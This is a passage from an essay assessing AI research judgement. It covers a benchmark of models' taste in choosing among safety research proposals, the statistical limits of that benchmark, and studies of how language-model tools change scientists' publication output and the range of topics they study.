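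Even the 60 percent is uncertain, because the best of 19 models answering 92 questions at random would typically score almost 60 percent. Baig and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over different versions of each question. Fable 5's score also rose from 48 to 60 percent when it had more time to think, and extra time helped by the same amount when it had to score proposals one at a time. None of the other four models in this comparison improved in both formats. More computing power therefore improves judgement only if the model already has some ability to judge, which is a reason to doubt that enough copies of a poor judge could replace a good one.

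The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. This caused some mistakes that had little to do with taste. Withholding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

The human score of 77 percent applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because the difference seemed clear. Researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time before the discussions, hardly more than chance, and 68 percent of the time among those who were very confident after a discussion. A fairer summary is that the models did worse than researchers who had talked the proposals over with a colleague.

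The benchmark could not reveal superhuman taste in any case. Assume that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every researcher picks it with the same probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

For this to equal 0.77, q has to be about 0.87. A perfect judge would therefore agree with the researchers only about 87 percent of the time, ten points more than they agree with each other. If the researchers share a mistaken fashion, a judge who doesn't follow it would agree with them even less often. To recognise taste better than a human's, someone would have to carry out the proposals and see which ones work.

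An AI can judge proposals poorly and still produce the brilliant steps in the Riemann proof, because the two tasks give very different feedback. In mathematics, Claude can learn quickly whether an idea works, both in training and while searching for a proof. Nobody can check in the same way whether a safety proposal would have led to something important. Williams raises a similar possibility about AI in general, that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. However, *TASTE* covers only models released by August 2026, and the unpublished tests that led Lifland to raise his estimates were evidently more encouraging.

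### Scientists who use AI tools

Most scientists use AI as a tool, so their records show how output changes when only some steps of research become easier. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the wording of papers to identify scientists who had started writing with language models. Their output then rose by 24 to 89 percent, depending on their field and background. The gains were largest for scientists with Asian names, many of whom write in a second language.

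This pattern suggests that AI helped with the writing rather than improving the research. Writing is only one of Shockley's eight hurdles, but a language model that helps a researcher clear it raises the number of papers even if the ideas are no better. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that polished prose has become a misleading sign of quality. Papers written with AI help were less likely to be published in a journal if their language was more sophisticated, while other papers were more likely to be.

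*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers a much longer period and includes older machine learning methods, which scientists use to analyse data. In its sample of 41 million natural science papers, scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. Selection probably explains part of this difference, because ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories are more likely to take up a new method and would have published more than their colleagues anyway.

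In the same paper, Hao and colleagues find that research using AI covers a range of topics about 5 percent narrower than other research. They think AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data, where the tools work best. If many scientists compete for the same discoveries, each can publish more while the field gains much less than their combined output suggests. A scientist who would otherwise have spent years collecting the first measurements of an obscure subject may instead analyse a well-known data set that others have already studied.
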